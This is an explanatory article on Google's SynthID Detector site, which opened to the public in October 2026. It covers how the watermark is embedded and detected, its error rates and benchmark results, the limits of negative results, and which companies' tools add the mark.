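# Google's SynthID Detector and its opening to the public in October 2026

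## What Google opened in October 2026

SynthID Detector is a website, synthid.com, where people can check whether an image, video or sound recording carries SynthID, a watermark for AI-made media. Google DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory, developed the watermark, and AI tools from Google and a few partner companies add it to the media they produce. The watermark is a signal in the pixels or sound that software can read but people do not notice. The website checks only for this signal, so it cannot identify AI-made media that lacks it.

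Google opened the site to the public worldwide on 7 October 2026, though only in English. Pushmeet Kohli, a vice-president at Google DeepMind, announced the opening in *We're making it easier to identify AI-generated content globally* (Kohli, 2026). Until then, only selected testers could use the site. Press reports of the opening date differ by a day. *Google's SynthID Detector gains public access and covers 4 companies* (Rijo, 2026) gives Tuesday 6 October, citing the news site TechCrunch. Google's post is dated 7 October, and *Google opens SynthID Detector to all to spot AI images, video, audio* (Constantin, 2026) also gives that Wednesday as the opening date.

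The site is free, but visitors must sign in with a Google, OpenAI or Apple account. Simons (2026), in *Google's cross-model AI detection tool is finally available for all*, asked a Google representative whether people could log in another way or check a file without logging in, and the representative repeated that those three accounts were the only options. Simons thought this was a poor choice for a tool that should be as accessible as possible, because it excludes anyone without an account at a big technology company.

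The public could already check for SynthID before October by uploading a file to Gemini, Google's chatbot, and asking whether Google's AI had created or altered it, as Google DeepMind explains on its product page, *Google SynthID*. Search and Chrome offer similar checks. But Gemini recognises only the marks of Google's own tools, as Simons points out, and OpenAI's checking page recognises only OpenAI's. The new site covers Google, OpenAI, Nvidia and the South Korean company Kakao, with Apple to follow "soon", according to the announcement text in Kitson (2026), *Google's AI content detector now available to the public*. It also returns a fixed result, whereas Gemini writes a conversational reply.

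### Watermarks, metadata and classifiers

The three main ways to judge whether a file is AI-made are to check it for a watermark, read its metadata, or run an AI classifier on it.

An AI tool adds a watermark when it makes the file. Gowal and Kohli (2023), in *Identifying AI-generated images with SynthID*, contrast invisible watermarks with the older practice of stamping a picture with a logo, which anyone can crop out. They designed SynthID to stay readable after someone adds a filter, changes the colours or saves the picture as a compressed JPEG. Because the watermark is in the pixels, a screenshot copies it too, even though the screenshot loses any information stored alongside the image in the original file.

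Metadata is the information that accompanies a file, such as who made it, when, and with what. Anyone can type false metadata into a file, so a group of companies, the Coalition for Content Provenance and Authenticity (C2PA), maintains a standard for signed records. Provenance means where a file came from and what people did to it afterwards. C2PA metadata, which Google also calls Content Credentials, records that history and adds a digital signature. If somebody alters the file without updating the record, the signature no longer matches. According to Google's *Verify AI-generated images, videos, and audio*, a help page for Gemini users, the record works like a digital passport for both AI and non-AI content. Richardson (2024) wrote in *How we're increasing transparency for gen AI content with the C2PA* that the purpose is to help people understand how content "was created and modified over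 time".

Content Credentials can identify a real photograph, which an AI watermark cannot do. Google's May 2026 post *Making it easier to understand how content was created and edited* describes how the Pixel 10 phone attaches them to a picture when the camera takes it. A later check can then confirm that the picture is an unaltered original. However, the record is only attached to the file, and Gowal and Kohli note that people can remove metadata by hand and that ordinary editing can lose it by accident.

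The two methods can be used together. In November 2025 Google began adding C2PA metadata to images from its Nano Banana Pro model, so they leave Google's servers with both a watermark and a signed record. *How we're bringing AI image verification to the Gemini app* (Kohli and Richardson, 2025) presents the metadata as a supplement to SynthID. SynthID Detector reads only the watermark. Reading the signed record requires another tool, such as Gemini, which has checked Content Credentials since May 2026.

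An AI classifier is software that guesses whether AI made a file from how it looks or sounds, without relying on any mark. EBU Spotlight (2026), a publication of the European Broadcasting Union, describes one from Nvidia called the Synthetic Video Detector. It searches a video for statistical traces that often appear in AI-made footage, scores each frame, and gives a probability that the whole video is synthetic. A classifier needs no cooperation from the company whose tool made the video, so in principle it can detect the output of any generator. EBU Spotlight's test of the demonstration version gave mixed results.

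Barring forgery or a misreading, a watermark or signed record establishes that a file passed through a tool that deliberately adds such marks. A classifier relies only on a file's resemblance to AI-generated media. Its output should be a probability, because real footage can share features with AI footage and a new generator may leave none of the traces the classifier learned to detect. Watermarks are firmer evidence, but a watermark detector provides no information about media from companies that don't add them.

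Both kinds of tool make two types of mistake. SynthID Detector gives a false positive when it reports a watermark in a file that has none, and a false negative when it finds no watermark in a file that has one.

SynthID Detector looks for SynthID watermarks, so it finds none in an AI-made picture from a company outside the SynthID scheme. The detector has worked correctly in this case. The result is not a false negative, because the picture has no watermark to find, and no improvement to the detector would change it. A user who took the result as proof that the picture was real would be mistaken.

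### Checking a file

A check starts with an upload. Rijo, following TechCrunch, lists 20 accepted formats:

- 11 for images: GIF, PNG, BMP, WEBP, AVIF, JPG and JPEG, HEIC and HEIF, TIF and TIFF
- 3 for video: MP4, MOV and WEBM
- 6 for audio: WAV, MP3, OGG, FLAC, AAC and M4A

The listed types are file extensions, so they include two for the same format in the case of JPG and JPEG, and of TIF and TIFF. The list does not include text, although a version of SynthID for text exists. In the site's FAQ, Google asks for the highest-quality copy available because heavy compression and editing make the mark harder to read. The original file is therefore better to upload than a copy that has passed through several phones. Google also sets daily limits and keeps a short-lived fingerprint of each upload.

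The site then gives one of two answers. Rijo reports that the FAQ defines "Watermark detected" to mean that the signal is present and that an AI model that uses SynthID likely generated or edited the file. "Watermark not detected" means that the site did not confidently detect the signal, which Google says does not entirely rule out AI generation or manipulation.

The FAQ gives two reasons why the detector may find no watermark in an AI-made file. First, the file may come from a model that did not use SynthID, either because the model's maker is not a partner or because the file was made before the maker adopted the watermark. OpenAI, for instance, adopted SynthID only in May 2026, so a picture that ChatGPT made in 2025 should not carry it. Second, heavy modification can weaken the signal until the detector no longer finds it. Before the public opening, EBU Spotlight came across a false negative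 that took no special skill to produce, when Google's system failed on a photograph of a screen showing a Google AI image.

The detector can therefore return "not detected" for an ordinary photograph, a fake from a generator outside the scheme, or a SynthID image that someone has badly degraded, and the result doesn't help the user tell them apart. It counts as evidence against AI only if the user already knows that an AI-made file would have come from a participating tool and reached the site in good condition. People who find a picture on social media seldom know either.

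For video and audio, the site also marks the segments in which it finds the watermark. If someone has cut a few seconds of AI footage into a real recording, a single verdict on the whole clip would mislead, but with marked segments the viewer can see which seconds to distrust. For still images, the site reports only whether a watermark is present, according to the FAQ. The earlier version for testers also indicated the areas of an image where the watermark was most likely.

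A positive answer is stronger than a negative one, but it also shows less than it seems to. Google illustrated the launch with a video of a raccoon eating at a small yellow table. The result beside it reads "SynthID was detected" and explains that the media "was made or edited with Google AI". Constantin points out that this doesn't specify which of the two happened. The same explanation would fit a scene generated entirely by AI or a real wedding photograph from which the couple had removed a litter bin with an AI editing tool that adds SynthID. Simons writes that the presence of the watermark "almost guarantees" that AI generated the file, which is a stronger claim than Google's. The mark indicates that a participating AI tool was used on the file at some point, but many disputes about pictures are over how much AI contributed.

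Google's sample result also warns that the file may have changed since. The watermark can survive later edits, so if someone pasted a false caption onto a harmless AI picture by hand, the detector would still find the mark but wouldn't show who added the caption. The phrase "made or edited" was in dispute within two weeks of the launch. Full Fact (2026), a British fact-checking organisation, reported on 21 October that the site had applied the phrase to images whose posters denied using AI, and that Google had since updated the detector.

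Google acknowledges in the FAQ that the system can, in very rare cases, report a watermark in content that never had one. The launch material that Rijo examined contains no error rates for the site, though DeepMind has published laboratory figures for a related version of the image watermark. Without a rate, "very rare" is hard to interpret. If, for illustration, the detector wrongly flagged one unmarked file in 100,000, a person checking a single photograph could mostly ignore the risk, but a service checking a million unmarked files a day would wrongly flag about ten of them. Google also says in the FAQ that no signal is completely robust and advises users to collect more than one piece of evidence before they decide anything.

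### From the first watermark to the public site

Google first released SynthID on 29 August 2023, as a test version for a limited number of customers of Vertex AI, its cloud service for building with AI models. It worked only on images from Imagen, a Google model that turns written descriptions into pictures.

Gowal and Kohli explain that that first version had three possible answers. "Detected" meant that Imagen had likely generated all or part of the image, and "not detected" meant that it was unlikely to have done so. "Possibly detected" came with advice to treat the image with caution. The public site of 2026 has no middle answer. Its "not detected" means that no confident signal was found, so it presumably includes doubtful cases. This answer is also harder to interpret than it was in 2023, when it applied to one model and a customer could read it as "probably not Imagen". Members of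 the public now submit files that might have come from any generator, and most of them want to know whether the files are real.

Google then extended the watermark to audio, video and text, and on 20 May 2025 it announced the first SynthID Detector. Kohli (2025), in *SynthID Detector*, invited journalists, media professionals and researchers to join a waiting list. This early portal was meant to check images, audio, video and text, but text and video detection came some weeks later.

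Thomson, Doyuran and Burgess (2025), in *Google's SynthID is the latest tool for catching AI-made content*, noted that only early testers could use the detector and that it worked mainly on content from Google's own services. Google has since removed the waiting list and added partners, so the detector now covers content from several companies, though its coverage is still limited.

Before opening the public website in October 2026, Google added SynthID checks to products that people already used. On 20 November 2025 it let Gemini app users upload an image and ask whether Google's AI had made it. Kohli and Richardson write in the announcement that Gemini looks for the watermark and also uses "its own reasoning" to reply, so the answer mixes the detector's finding with the chatbot's other conclusions. Video checks followed in December. In May 2026 Google added SynthID checks to Search, with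 Chrome to follow over the next weeks.

Google has published running totals along the way.

| Date | Media marked with SynthID | Checks | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| May 2025 | over 10 billion pieces of content | no figure | Kohli |
| November 2025 | over 20 billion pieces of content | no figure | Kohli and Richardson |
| May 2026 | over 100 billion images and videos, and 60,000 years of audio | 50 million in total, in the Gemini app | Google |
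| October 2026 | over 180 billion images and videos, and 240,000 years of audio | over 1 million a day, in Search, Gemini and Chrome | Constantin |

These are Google's own counts. The 2025 figures cover "pieces of content", which may include text and audio, while the 2026 figures count images and videos separately from audio. Between May and October 2026, Google marked about 80 billion more images and videos, or over half a billion a day, and the audio total quadrupled.

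The totals show how much Google marks, but not how much AI-made media carries no SynthID mark. A user would need to know the unmarked amount to judge how often the site will miss a fake. The 180 billion marked files could be most of the world's AI pictures and videos or a modest part of them.

Use of the checks has also grown from a low base. If the 50 million checks in Gemini began with the November 2025 launch, they averaged about 280,000 a day up to May 2026. October's figure of over a million a day also covers Search and Chrome, so some of the rise comes from counting more products. Even at October's rate, people run roughly one check for every 500 to 600 images and videos that Google newly marks.

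## How the watermark is put in and read out

*SynthID-Image* (Gowal, Bunel and colleagues, October 2025) is the fullest account of the image watermark. It describes the system that marks Google's AI-made pictures and reports tests of a variant that Google offers to partner companies. The system has two parts, both trained on examples. An encoder slightly changes the pixels of a finished picture, and a decoder checks pictures for those changes.

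The decoder works from the uploaded file alone, without the unmarked original or the prompt that produced the picture. A public checking site needs this because someone who finds a picture on social media has only that copy. It also makes detection harder, since the decoder can't compare the copy with the original.

### What the encoder and decoder learn

Write x for an image, f for the encoder and g for the decoder. Then f(x) is the marked copy of x, and g answers +1 for "marked" or −1 for "unmarked". In the simplest version, training looks for the f and g that make this average as small as possible:

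E[ ℓ(g(f(x)), +1) + ℓ(g(x), −1) ], subject to d(x, f(x)) ≤ ε

Here ℓ is the penalty for a wrong answer, and E means the average over many images. The left-hand penalty applies when the decoder misses the mark in a marked copy, and the right-hand one when it reports a mark in the untouched original. The condition at the end limits how much the encoder may change the image. The function d measures how different two pictures look to a person, and ε is the largest difference allowed. Without that limit, the encoder could make the mark easy to detect by putting something as visible as a black square in the corner of every picture.

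A mark that survived only in untouched files would be nearly useless, because people crop pictures, brighten them and send them through apps that compress them. The full version therefore adds an edit, τ, which training draws at random from a collection of common ones:

E[ ℓ(g(τ(f(x))), +1) + ℓ(g(τ(x)), −1) ], subject to d(x, f(x)) ≤ ε

The average now covers both images and edits, so the encoder has to put its signal where the decoder can still detect it after an edit. Unmarked pictures are edited too, so the decoder learns not to mistake compression noise or a tilted horizon for a watermark.

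The decoder produces a score, and after training, a threshold turns that score into a yes or no. Training uses a smoother penalty than a count of right and wrong answers, because a count doesn't show which small adjustment would help.

The formula measures average performance over ordinary edits, so a decoder could score very well and still fail on a rare edit that an attacker has searched for. Gowal and colleagues treat deliberate removal and forgery as a separate problem.

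### Why the mark goes on after generation

Other researchers build the watermark into the generator, for instance by hiding a pattern in the random noise that an image model starts from. Some of these methods don't reduce image quality, though they can make a model's pictures less varied. SynthID alters a picture that already exists, so it always reduces quality somewhat, and the encoder has to keep the loss too small to see.

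Gowal and colleagues accepted that drawback mainly for practical reasons. Google runs many generators and keeps replacing them. If each had its own built-in mark, a checking service would need a detector for every version of every generator and would have to run them all on each upload. Each extra detector would also add to the chance of a false positive. If a single mark is added at the end, one decoder can serve every model, and the payload can record which model made the picture. A partner company can add the mark without redesigning its generator or revealing how it works. Engineers can also update the watermark or switch it off without changing the generator.

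Speed also mattered, because reading a built-in mark can mean running part of the generator backwards to recover the starting noise, which is slow. Gowal and colleagues expected detection to run orders of magnitude more often than marking, as search engines and social networks would scan most of what people share. In Google's published counts, marking outnumbers detection, but those counts include only checks in Search, Gemini and Chrome, not the automatic scanning of the web that Gowal and colleagues expected.

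Watermarking a still image adds a delay, because the encoder can't start until the image is complete. The team aimed to keep this delay to a single-digit percentage of the generation time. For video and audio, most of the marking can happen while the rest of the clip is still being generated.

Google can replace the decoder on its servers at any time, but it can't take back pictures already in circulation. A weakness in an old encoder therefore still affects every picture it marked, and the detector has to keep recognising old marks as well as new ones.

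### Invisibility, robustness and payload size

A stronger mark is easier to find after editing and can carry more information, but people are more likely to see it. Gowal and colleagues call this the trade-off between quality, robustness and payload, and they could not eliminate it. The limit ε caps the change the encoder may make, and the detection signal and the payload bits must share that allowance.

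The payload is a string of bits. With C bits the encoder can write any of 2 to the power C different messages, and the decoder must recover the right one, c, after an edit:

E[ ℓ(g(τ(f(x, c))), c) ], again subject to the limit on visible change

A longer message requires the decoder to recover more bits correctly from the same pixels. SynthID-O, the variant for partners, carries 136 bits in a 512 by 512 pixel image. DeepMind treats detection and payload as separate problems, so the decoder gives one score for whether a watermark is present and further scores for the individual bits. Many other methods have no separate detection score and instead count how many decoded bits match a known message.

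Some pictures hide a watermark better than others. Small changes disappear in the fine texture of a forest photograph, but they are much easier to see in a flat logo, a slow gradient or a black-and-white drawing. For these pictures, the encoder must either leave a weaker mark or risk a visible one. Gowal and colleagues call them corner cases and note that standard image collections rarely include them, although people often ask AI tools for them. One of their remedies is to leave nearly uniform images unmarked.

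This matters when interpreting a negative result. Google's help page for the check in Gemini lists "Not enough details to watermark" and "Likely too small an edit" among common reasons for an unclear answer. So a picture can come straight from a participating tool, with no later damage, and still carry no readable mark. The FAQ attributes missed AI files to an outside generator or heavy modification, neither of which covers that case.

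### Testing whether people can see it

The function d in the formulas stands for human perception, which no software measures well. Standard measures compare two pictures mathematically, and in DeepMind's tests they missed small but obvious blemishes. Two rival watermarks, TrustMark-Q and VideoSeal-0.0, did well on these measures but badly with human viewers. The team used such measures for quick comparisons between versions and relied on people for the final judgement.

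During development, team members looked at an original picture and its marked copy side by side and guessed which was which. The target was a success rate within ten points of 50%, roughly what chance would produce. The test was strict because the team could zoom in, had learned what earlier versions of the mark looked like, and deliberately included pictures that were hard to mark.

The published study used outside raters and a more realistic set-up. DeepMind generated 1,000 pictures with its Imagen model in 25 categories, including logos, line drawings and historic photographs. For each watermarking method it collected 10,000 ratings, half on marked pictures and half on unmarked ones. Raters saw one version at a time and looked for visible flaws. DeepMind also included ten extra pictures with obvious flaws and discarded the ratings of anyone who spotted fewer than 70% of them.

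AI-made pictures often have flaws without any watermark, so the measure is the difference in how often raters find flaws in marked and unmarked pictures. If raters found flaws in 20% of unmarked pictures and 25% of marked ones, the watermark would have added a visible flaw to at least 5% of the pictures. By this measure, SynthID-O did best of the eight methods compared, and StegaStamp, an older method known for its robustness, did worst.

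DeepMind calls a mark invisible if the two groups show no statistically significant difference. This is a reasonable working rule, but the result depends on the size of the study. With 5,000 ratings in each group, an increase of about one percentage point could easily go undetected. At Google's volumes, even that increase would affect a great many pictures, though it would hardly be a serious harm to any one viewer.

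### From a score to an answer

The decoder tends to give marked pictures high scores and unmarked pictures low ones. Heavy editing lowers the scores of marked pictures, making them harder to tell from unmarked ones. Wherever the operator sets the threshold, some pictures may be misclassified. Raising it reduces false detections but increases the number of marked pictures missed, and lowering it does the reverse.

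Gowal and colleagues judge an upload's score by comparing it with the scores of a calibration set, a collection of pictures known to be unmarked and not used in training. Several earlier methods instead choose a threshold by calculating how often chance alone would produce a convincing match, assuming that each payload bit read from an unmarked picture behaves like a fair coin. Gowal and colleagues point out that the bits usually don't behave this way, so the calculated rate can be wrong.

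The result is a conformal p-value. If the calibration set holds n unmarked pictures, the p-value of an upload x is:

p₀(x) = (1 + the number of calibration pictures that score at least as high as x) / (n + 1)

Suppose none of 999 calibration pictures scores as high as the upload. Then p₀ = (1 + 0) / (999 + 1) = 1/1000. If 49 of them score as high, p₀ = 50/1000, or 5%, and the upload's score is much less unusual.

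If the upload is unmarked and resembles the calibration pictures, it is no more likely than any other member of the group of 1,000 to have the top score, so its chance of coming first is one in a thousand. An operator who reports a watermark only when p₀ is at most 0.1% will therefore wrongly flag at most 0.1% of such files, however the scores are distributed.

The size of the calibration set limits how strict the test can be. With 999 unmarked pictures, the p-value cannot fall below 1/1000. To promise at most one false positive in 100,000, an operator would need at least 99,999.

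A second calibration set, of marked pictures, supports a similar calculation from the other side:

p₁(x) = (1 + the number of marked calibration pictures that score no higher than x) / (n + 1)

A low p₁ means that the upload scores unusually low for a marked picture. With both values, the system can abstain when the evidence is poor. Suppose the cut-off is 1% and an upload has p₀ = 3% and p₁ = 5%. Its score is rather high for an unmarked picture and rather low for a marked one, but neither value is below the cut-off, so the system can't rule out either possibility and the result is "unclear". Abstaining lets an operator limit false positives and false negatives at the same time, but some uploads get no answer.

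The "possibly detected" answer of 2023 was an abstention of this kind. Popular Science's *Google made an invisible watermark for AI-generated images* assumed that the answer would also cover areas of a picture that only resemble a watermark. Gemini, unlike the public site, can still report a result as unclear.

The system can handle the payload in the same way, by testing which of the messages in use fit the bits it has read and abstaining if several fit. Gowal and colleagues write that the number of messages that fit is often a good sign of whether someone has tampered with the file.

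After launch, an operator can correct some problems without retraining the decoder by adding pictures, including edited copies, to the calibration set. If the set includes several edited copies of each picture, the formal guarantee weakens to twice the stated error rate, although Gowal and colleagues never saw such a loss in practice.

The guarantee depends on uploads resembling the calibration pictures. If people upload a kind of photograph that the set lacks, the real rate of false positives could be higher than promised. This can't be worked out from the formula. It requires checking real files, as Full Fact did when it found five apparently real images that the public site had flagged.

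### The benchmark

DeepMind tested SynthID-O detection on 10,000 photographs from ImageNet, a standard research collection. It used photographs because it considered photo-realistic pictures the most likely source of misinformation. The team applied 30 kinds of edit to each photograph, at 512 by 512 pixels, with and without the watermark. It chose edits that anyone can make on a phone or in a social media app and that leave the content recognisable, including rotations, flips, filters, compression and overlaid text.

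The test had two rounds, one with the strength of each edit chosen at random within a set range and one with every edit at its harshest setting. DeepMind gave each watermarking method a single threshold for all edits, set so that on average 0.1% of unmarked photographs triggered a false positive under the harshest edits. The single threshold matters because, in real use, the edits to a file are unknown and a detector can't adjust its threshold to suit them.

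SynthID-O detected 99.98% of watermarked photographs after edits of random strength and 99.72% after the harshest edits. The next best method, a watermark from researchers at Meta called WAM, detected 90.62% and 83.37%, respectively.

| Type of edit | SynthID-O, random strength | WAM, random strength | SynthID-O, harshest | WAM, harshest |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All 30 edits | 99.98% | 90.62% | 99.72% | 83.37% |
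| Colour | 100.00% | 81.29% | 100.00% | 84.00% |
| Noise | 99.98% | 100.00% | 99.96% | 100.00% |
| Overlay | 100.00% | 100.00% | 100.00% | 100.00% |
| Quality | 99.99% | 99.97% | 99.99% | 99.38% |
| Spatial | 99.98% | 84.34% | 99.97% | 76.04% |
| Combinations | 99.96% | 96.08% | 98.06% | 55.96% |

WAM's lead under noise is tiny, and most of the gap between the two methods comes from colour changes, geometric changes and combinations of edits. WAM did slightly better with the harshest colour edits than with random ones, so the strongest setting of an edit does not always do the most damage. StegaStamp also caught every marked photograph in the noise and quality tests, but only about a quarter of those with spatial edits, and people saw its marks more often than those of any other method.

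Combinations of edits were also the hardest for SynthID-O, which missed nearly 2% of marked photographs when several harsh edits were applied together. Photographing a screen is a natural example, because the camera changes the angle, colours and sharpness at once. The European Broadcasting Union's testers got a false negative from Google's system on a photograph of a screen.

Editing a picture affects the payload more than it affects detection. SynthID-O read 99.59% of individual bits correctly after random edits and 98.07% after the harshest. The latter means an average of between two and three wrong bits out of 136 per picture. Under harsh combinations of edits, the figure fell to 89.46%, or about 14 wrong bits. DeepMind ran this test without error correction, and a working system can repeat information across the payload so that it stays readable despite a few wrong bits. Still, the watermark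 in a badly damaged picture may well be detectable after the part that identifies the tool has become unreadable.

Using a separate detection score seems to have been a good decision. When DeepMind instead counted matching payload bits, as most rival methods do, SynthID-O's result under the harshest edits fell from 99.72% to just under 99%.

These results are strong, but they may not fully apply to the public site. DeepMind ran the tests itself and chose the edits. It trains its own system on a wide range of edits but used the rival methods as released. ImageNet has few of the logos and flat drawings that are hard to mark. Image size also matters, and small copies are common on social media. When DeepMind repeated the test at the photographs' original sizes, which average 469 by 387 pixels, SynthID-O still caught more than 97% under the harshest edits, but it could have missed up to about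 ten times as many as before.

SynthID-O is the variant for partners. As Rijo notes, the benchmark doesn't measure the public website, and Google has not published the site's error rates. DeepMind chose the 0.1% false positive rate as a common basis for comparing methods, and the site may well use a stricter threshold.

### What a positive result is worth

Suppose a detector performs exactly as SynthID-O did under the harshest edits, catching 99.72% of marked files and wrongly flagging 0.1% of unmarked ones. The chance that a flagged file is really marked also depends on what share of the files were marked to begin with. A positive result is therefore not necessarily 99.9% certain to be right, because the 0.1% is the share of unmarked files that get flagged, not the share of flagged files that are unmarked.

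Suppose 200,000 of a million files carry the watermark. The detector would flag 199,440 of them, along with 800 of the 800,000 unmarked files. Of the 200,240 flagged files, 99.6% would carry the watermark.

Now suppose only 1,000 of the million files are marked. The detector catches about 997 of them, but it also wrongly flags 0.1% of the 999,000 unmarked files, which is 999. About half of the files it flags are now unmarked, even though its error rates haven't changed.

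| Marked files in a million | Correct alarms | False alarms | Share of alarms that are right |
|---|---|---|---|
| 200,000 | 199,440 | 800 | 99.6% |
| 10,000 | 9,972 | 990 | 91.0% |
| 1,000 | 997 | 999 | 50.0% |

In general, if a fraction π of the files is marked, T is the true positive rate and F the false positive rate, then:

share of alarms that are right = πT / (πT + (1 − π)F)

When the share of files that are marked equals the false positive rate F, about half of the flagged files are actually marked. If F is 0.1%, this happens when one file in a thousand is marked.

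Which row of the table applies depends on who is checking and why. People who upload a picture usually have some reason to suspect it, so marked files are probably more common among uploads than on the web as a whole. A picture agency that checked every photograph from its own trusted staff would be nearer the bottom row, where many of the alarms would wrongly flag honest photographers' work.

The false positive rate matters far more here than a fraction of a per cent in the true positive rate. If the detector wrongly flagged one unmarked file in 100,000 and still caught as many marked ones, the bottom row would have about 10 false alarms instead of 999, and 99% of alarms would be right. Google says false positives are very rare, which suggests a rate below one in a thousand, but it gives no number, so no one outside the company can fill in the table for the real site.

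A second piece of evidence can reduce false alarms, as a stricter threshold does. Gowal and colleagues explored storing a compact fingerprint of each AI-made picture in a database that could later be searched for a match. If such a search wrongly matched one unmarked file in 100, and its mistakes were independent of the watermark detector's, requiring both a match and a detected watermark would cut the 999 false alarms to about 10. However, storing the fingerprints is expensive, and false matches multiply as the database grows. Simpler evidence, such as an earlier copy of the photograph or the camera's original file, can help in the same way.

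By the same arithmetic, negative results look very reliable. In the case with 200,000 marked files, the detector misses 560, so fewer than one in a thousand of the files it clears have a watermark. But a file without a watermark may still be AI-made, because this calculation counts AI-made pictures from outside the SynthID scheme as unmarked.

### Video and audio

Much less is public about the other two kinds of media the site accepts. For video, Google DeepMind's *Watermarking AI-generated text and video with SynthID* (2024) describes a technique, inspired by the image watermark, that marks the pixels of every frame. An older product page, Google DeepMind's *SynthID*, adds that the mark should survive cropping and changes in frame rate. Neither source gives an error rate.

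SynthID marks every frame of a video, so a short excerpt still contains the watermark and the site can point to particular segments. But Google warns on its Gemini help page that a watermark in one portion of a video doesn't mean that all of that portion carries it.

The image benchmark can't supply the missing numbers, partly because a video gives the detector many chances to be wrong. A ten-second clip at 24 frames per second has 240 frames. If a detector judged each frame separately, with a 0.1% chance of a false positive, about 21% of unmarked clips would have at least one false alarm. Neighbouring frames look alike, so their errors would tend to occur together and the true figure would differ. A sensible video detector would combine evidence from many frames before reporting a result, and its error rate would depend on how well it did so. DeepMind has not published how SynthID does this.

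Google DeepMind's *Transforming the future of music creation* (2023) introduced the audio watermark along with the music generator Lyria. In the method it describes, the system first turns the sound wave into a spectrogram, a two-dimensional chart of how strong each frequency is at each moment. It then adds the watermark to the chart and converts the chart back into sound so that listeners don't hear the difference. DeepMind designed the mark to survive added noise, MP3 compression and changes of speed, and the detector can look for it at different points in a track. Again, there are no published detection rates.

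Audio may be harder. *CRAW* (Chernin and Fetaya, 2026) cites recent studies in which existing audio watermarks of the same general type, those added after generation, failed when the sound passed through neural codecs or denoisers. A neural codec compresses sound into a compact code, then uses a trained model to build a new waveform from it. It aims to keep what a listener would notice, so it can discard an inaudible watermark. Denoisers, which clean up recordings, have a similar effect. Both are routine in storing and sending sound, so a voice message could lose its watermark without anyone meaning to remove it.

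Chernin and Fetaya's summary of the problem covers audio watermarks in general, and SynthID may do better or worse than the rest. Gowal and colleagues think their lessons about deployment and threats also apply to audio, but they measured rates only for still images. A person who uploads a suspicious voice recording to the site therefore has even less evidence to rely on than one who uploads a photograph.

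## Which companies' media the detector recognises

Within weeks of SynthID Detector's public opening, Apple joined Google, OpenAI, Nvidia and Kakao in adding the watermark. Each company chooses which of its products add it, so a file from a participating company may have no watermark.

| Company | When it joined | What carries the watermark |
|---|---|---|
| Google | August 2023 | Images from Imagen, video from Veo, audio from Lyria, output of Gemini models |
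| Nvidia | March 2025 | Video from its hosted Cosmos service |
| OpenAI | 19 May 2026 | Images from ChatGPT, Codex and the API; some audio since 31 July |
| Kakao | 20 May 2026 | Images and video from two Kanana models, planned for the second half of 2026 |
| Apple | Announced June 2026, began with iOS 27.2 | Pictures from Image Playground and Image Wand; photos edited with three AI tools |

The detector's coverage is broadest for Google's own media. The main gap for users of the public site is Gemini's text. Thomson and colleagues listed it among the media that Google marks, but the site doesn't accept text.

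Nvidia was the first outside company to join, as Google Cloud's *NVIDIA, Alphabet and Google Collaborate to Drive Future of Agentic and Physical* (2025) announced on 18 March 2025. The watermark went on video from Cosmos, a family of models that generate realistic scenes, largely for training robots and self-driving cars. Few fakes on social media are likely to come from Cosmos, so Nvidia's membership probably matters less to the public than OpenAI's.

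Kakao runs KakaoTalk, South Korea's main messaging app. Kakao (2026) announced that it would add SynthID to its image model, Kanana-Kollage, and its video model, Kanana-Kinema. It planned to start with Kanana Template, a feature that turns pictures from a chat into short AI videos. Those videos already show a Kanana logo.

Apple (2026) announced in June that pictures from Image Playground, its image generator, would carry a hidden SynthID watermark. In late October, Chawake (2026) reported in *iOS 27.2 adds hidden SynthID watermark to AI images on iPhone* that the update would also mark some photographs edited with AI. Apple gave the details in a support document of 5 November, summarised in IT之家's *肉眼不可见：苹果iOS 27.2新增隐形水印，AI生图/修图均有迹可查* (2026). Besides the image generators, the document lists Clean Up, Extend and Spatial Reframing, three editing tools in the Photos app. A photograph taken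 with a camera gets the watermark if it is edited with one of these tools.

If an iPhone owner uses Clean Up to remove a stranger from a photo, SynthID Detector should flag the edited file. The owner may not expect this, since Ubergizmo's *Your iPhone Photos Get Invisible AI Watermarks; How To Check* (2026) reports that Apple added the watermarks quietly. WinFuture's *iOS-Fotos* (2026) notes that the phone can't read the watermark; Apple's document sends users to synthid.com. As more phones get the update, more of the site's positive results will probably come from real photographs with small edits.

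### OpenAI's adoption

OpenAI's decision to join matters most for the public because ChatGPT is one of the most widely used ways to make pictures with AI. OpenAI announced three steps on 19 May in *Advancing content provenance for a safer, more transparent AI ecosystem* (2026). It began adding SynthID to images from ChatGPT, from its coding tool Codex and from its API, which lets other companies' software use its models. It completed the C2PA coalition's conformance process, which gives other platforms a trusted way to read its signed records and pass them on. It also opened a preview of a public page where people could check whether an image came from OpenAI.

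In 2024, OpenAI began attaching signed records called Content Credentials to images from DALL·E 3, and it later did the same for videos from Sora. It added the watermark because those records are easy to lose. The watermark is more likely to survive but holds less information.

On 31 July OpenAI extended the watermark to some of the audio its tools make and let developers run checks from their own software. On 5 October it announced a similar effort for text in the European Union. It has not announced SynthID for video, so although SynthID Detector accepts video files, the detector may well return "not detected" for an unaltered clip from an OpenAI tool.

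OpenAI's checking page now accepts images, audio files and PDFs, and looks for both C2PA metadata and a SynthID watermark. OpenAI's developer guide, *Content provenance*, shows that the software reports the two separately for an image. In the guide's example, the check finds a valid signed record that names OpenAI as the issuer and gives the model and time of creation, but it finds no watermark. For audio, the software reports only on SynthID.

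Two separate results can help explain what has happened to an image:

| C2PA metadata | SynthID | A likely explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Found | Found | The file is close to the form in which it left OpenAI |
| Found | Not found | The image predates May 2026, or its watermark is too weak to read |
| Not found | Found | Someone took a screenshot or uploaded the image to a site that removed the metadata |
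| Not found | Not found | The image came from elsewhere, or it has lost both signals |

These explanations are inferences, and images with other histories could produce the same results. When the page finds neither signal, OpenAI draws no conclusion about whether its tools made the image, because people can strip both. OpenAI explains on its help page that a signal means its tools generated or exported the content, not necessarily that AI invented everything in it.

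The second row of the table shows an advantage of OpenAI's page over SynthID Detector, which doesn't read metadata. An original file that ChatGPT made in 2025 should have a signed record in its metadata but no watermark, so OpenAI's page may recognise it when Google's site can't. EBU Spotlight warns that OpenAI's page will miss content from before the company adopted watermarks. This is likely if the metadata has been lost, as it often has by the time a picture reaches social media.

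EBU Spotlight also notes that the page can't check video, so some journalists upload screenshots from a clip instead. A positive result on a screenshot would be informative about that frame, but a negative one means little if the video never had a watermark.

### What the shared site adds

Before October, Gemini recognised only Google's marks and OpenAI's page recognised only OpenAI's, so people who found a suspicious picture had to guess which company's tool might have made it. Someone who tried only Gemini could get a negative answer for a ChatGPT picture with a readable watermark.

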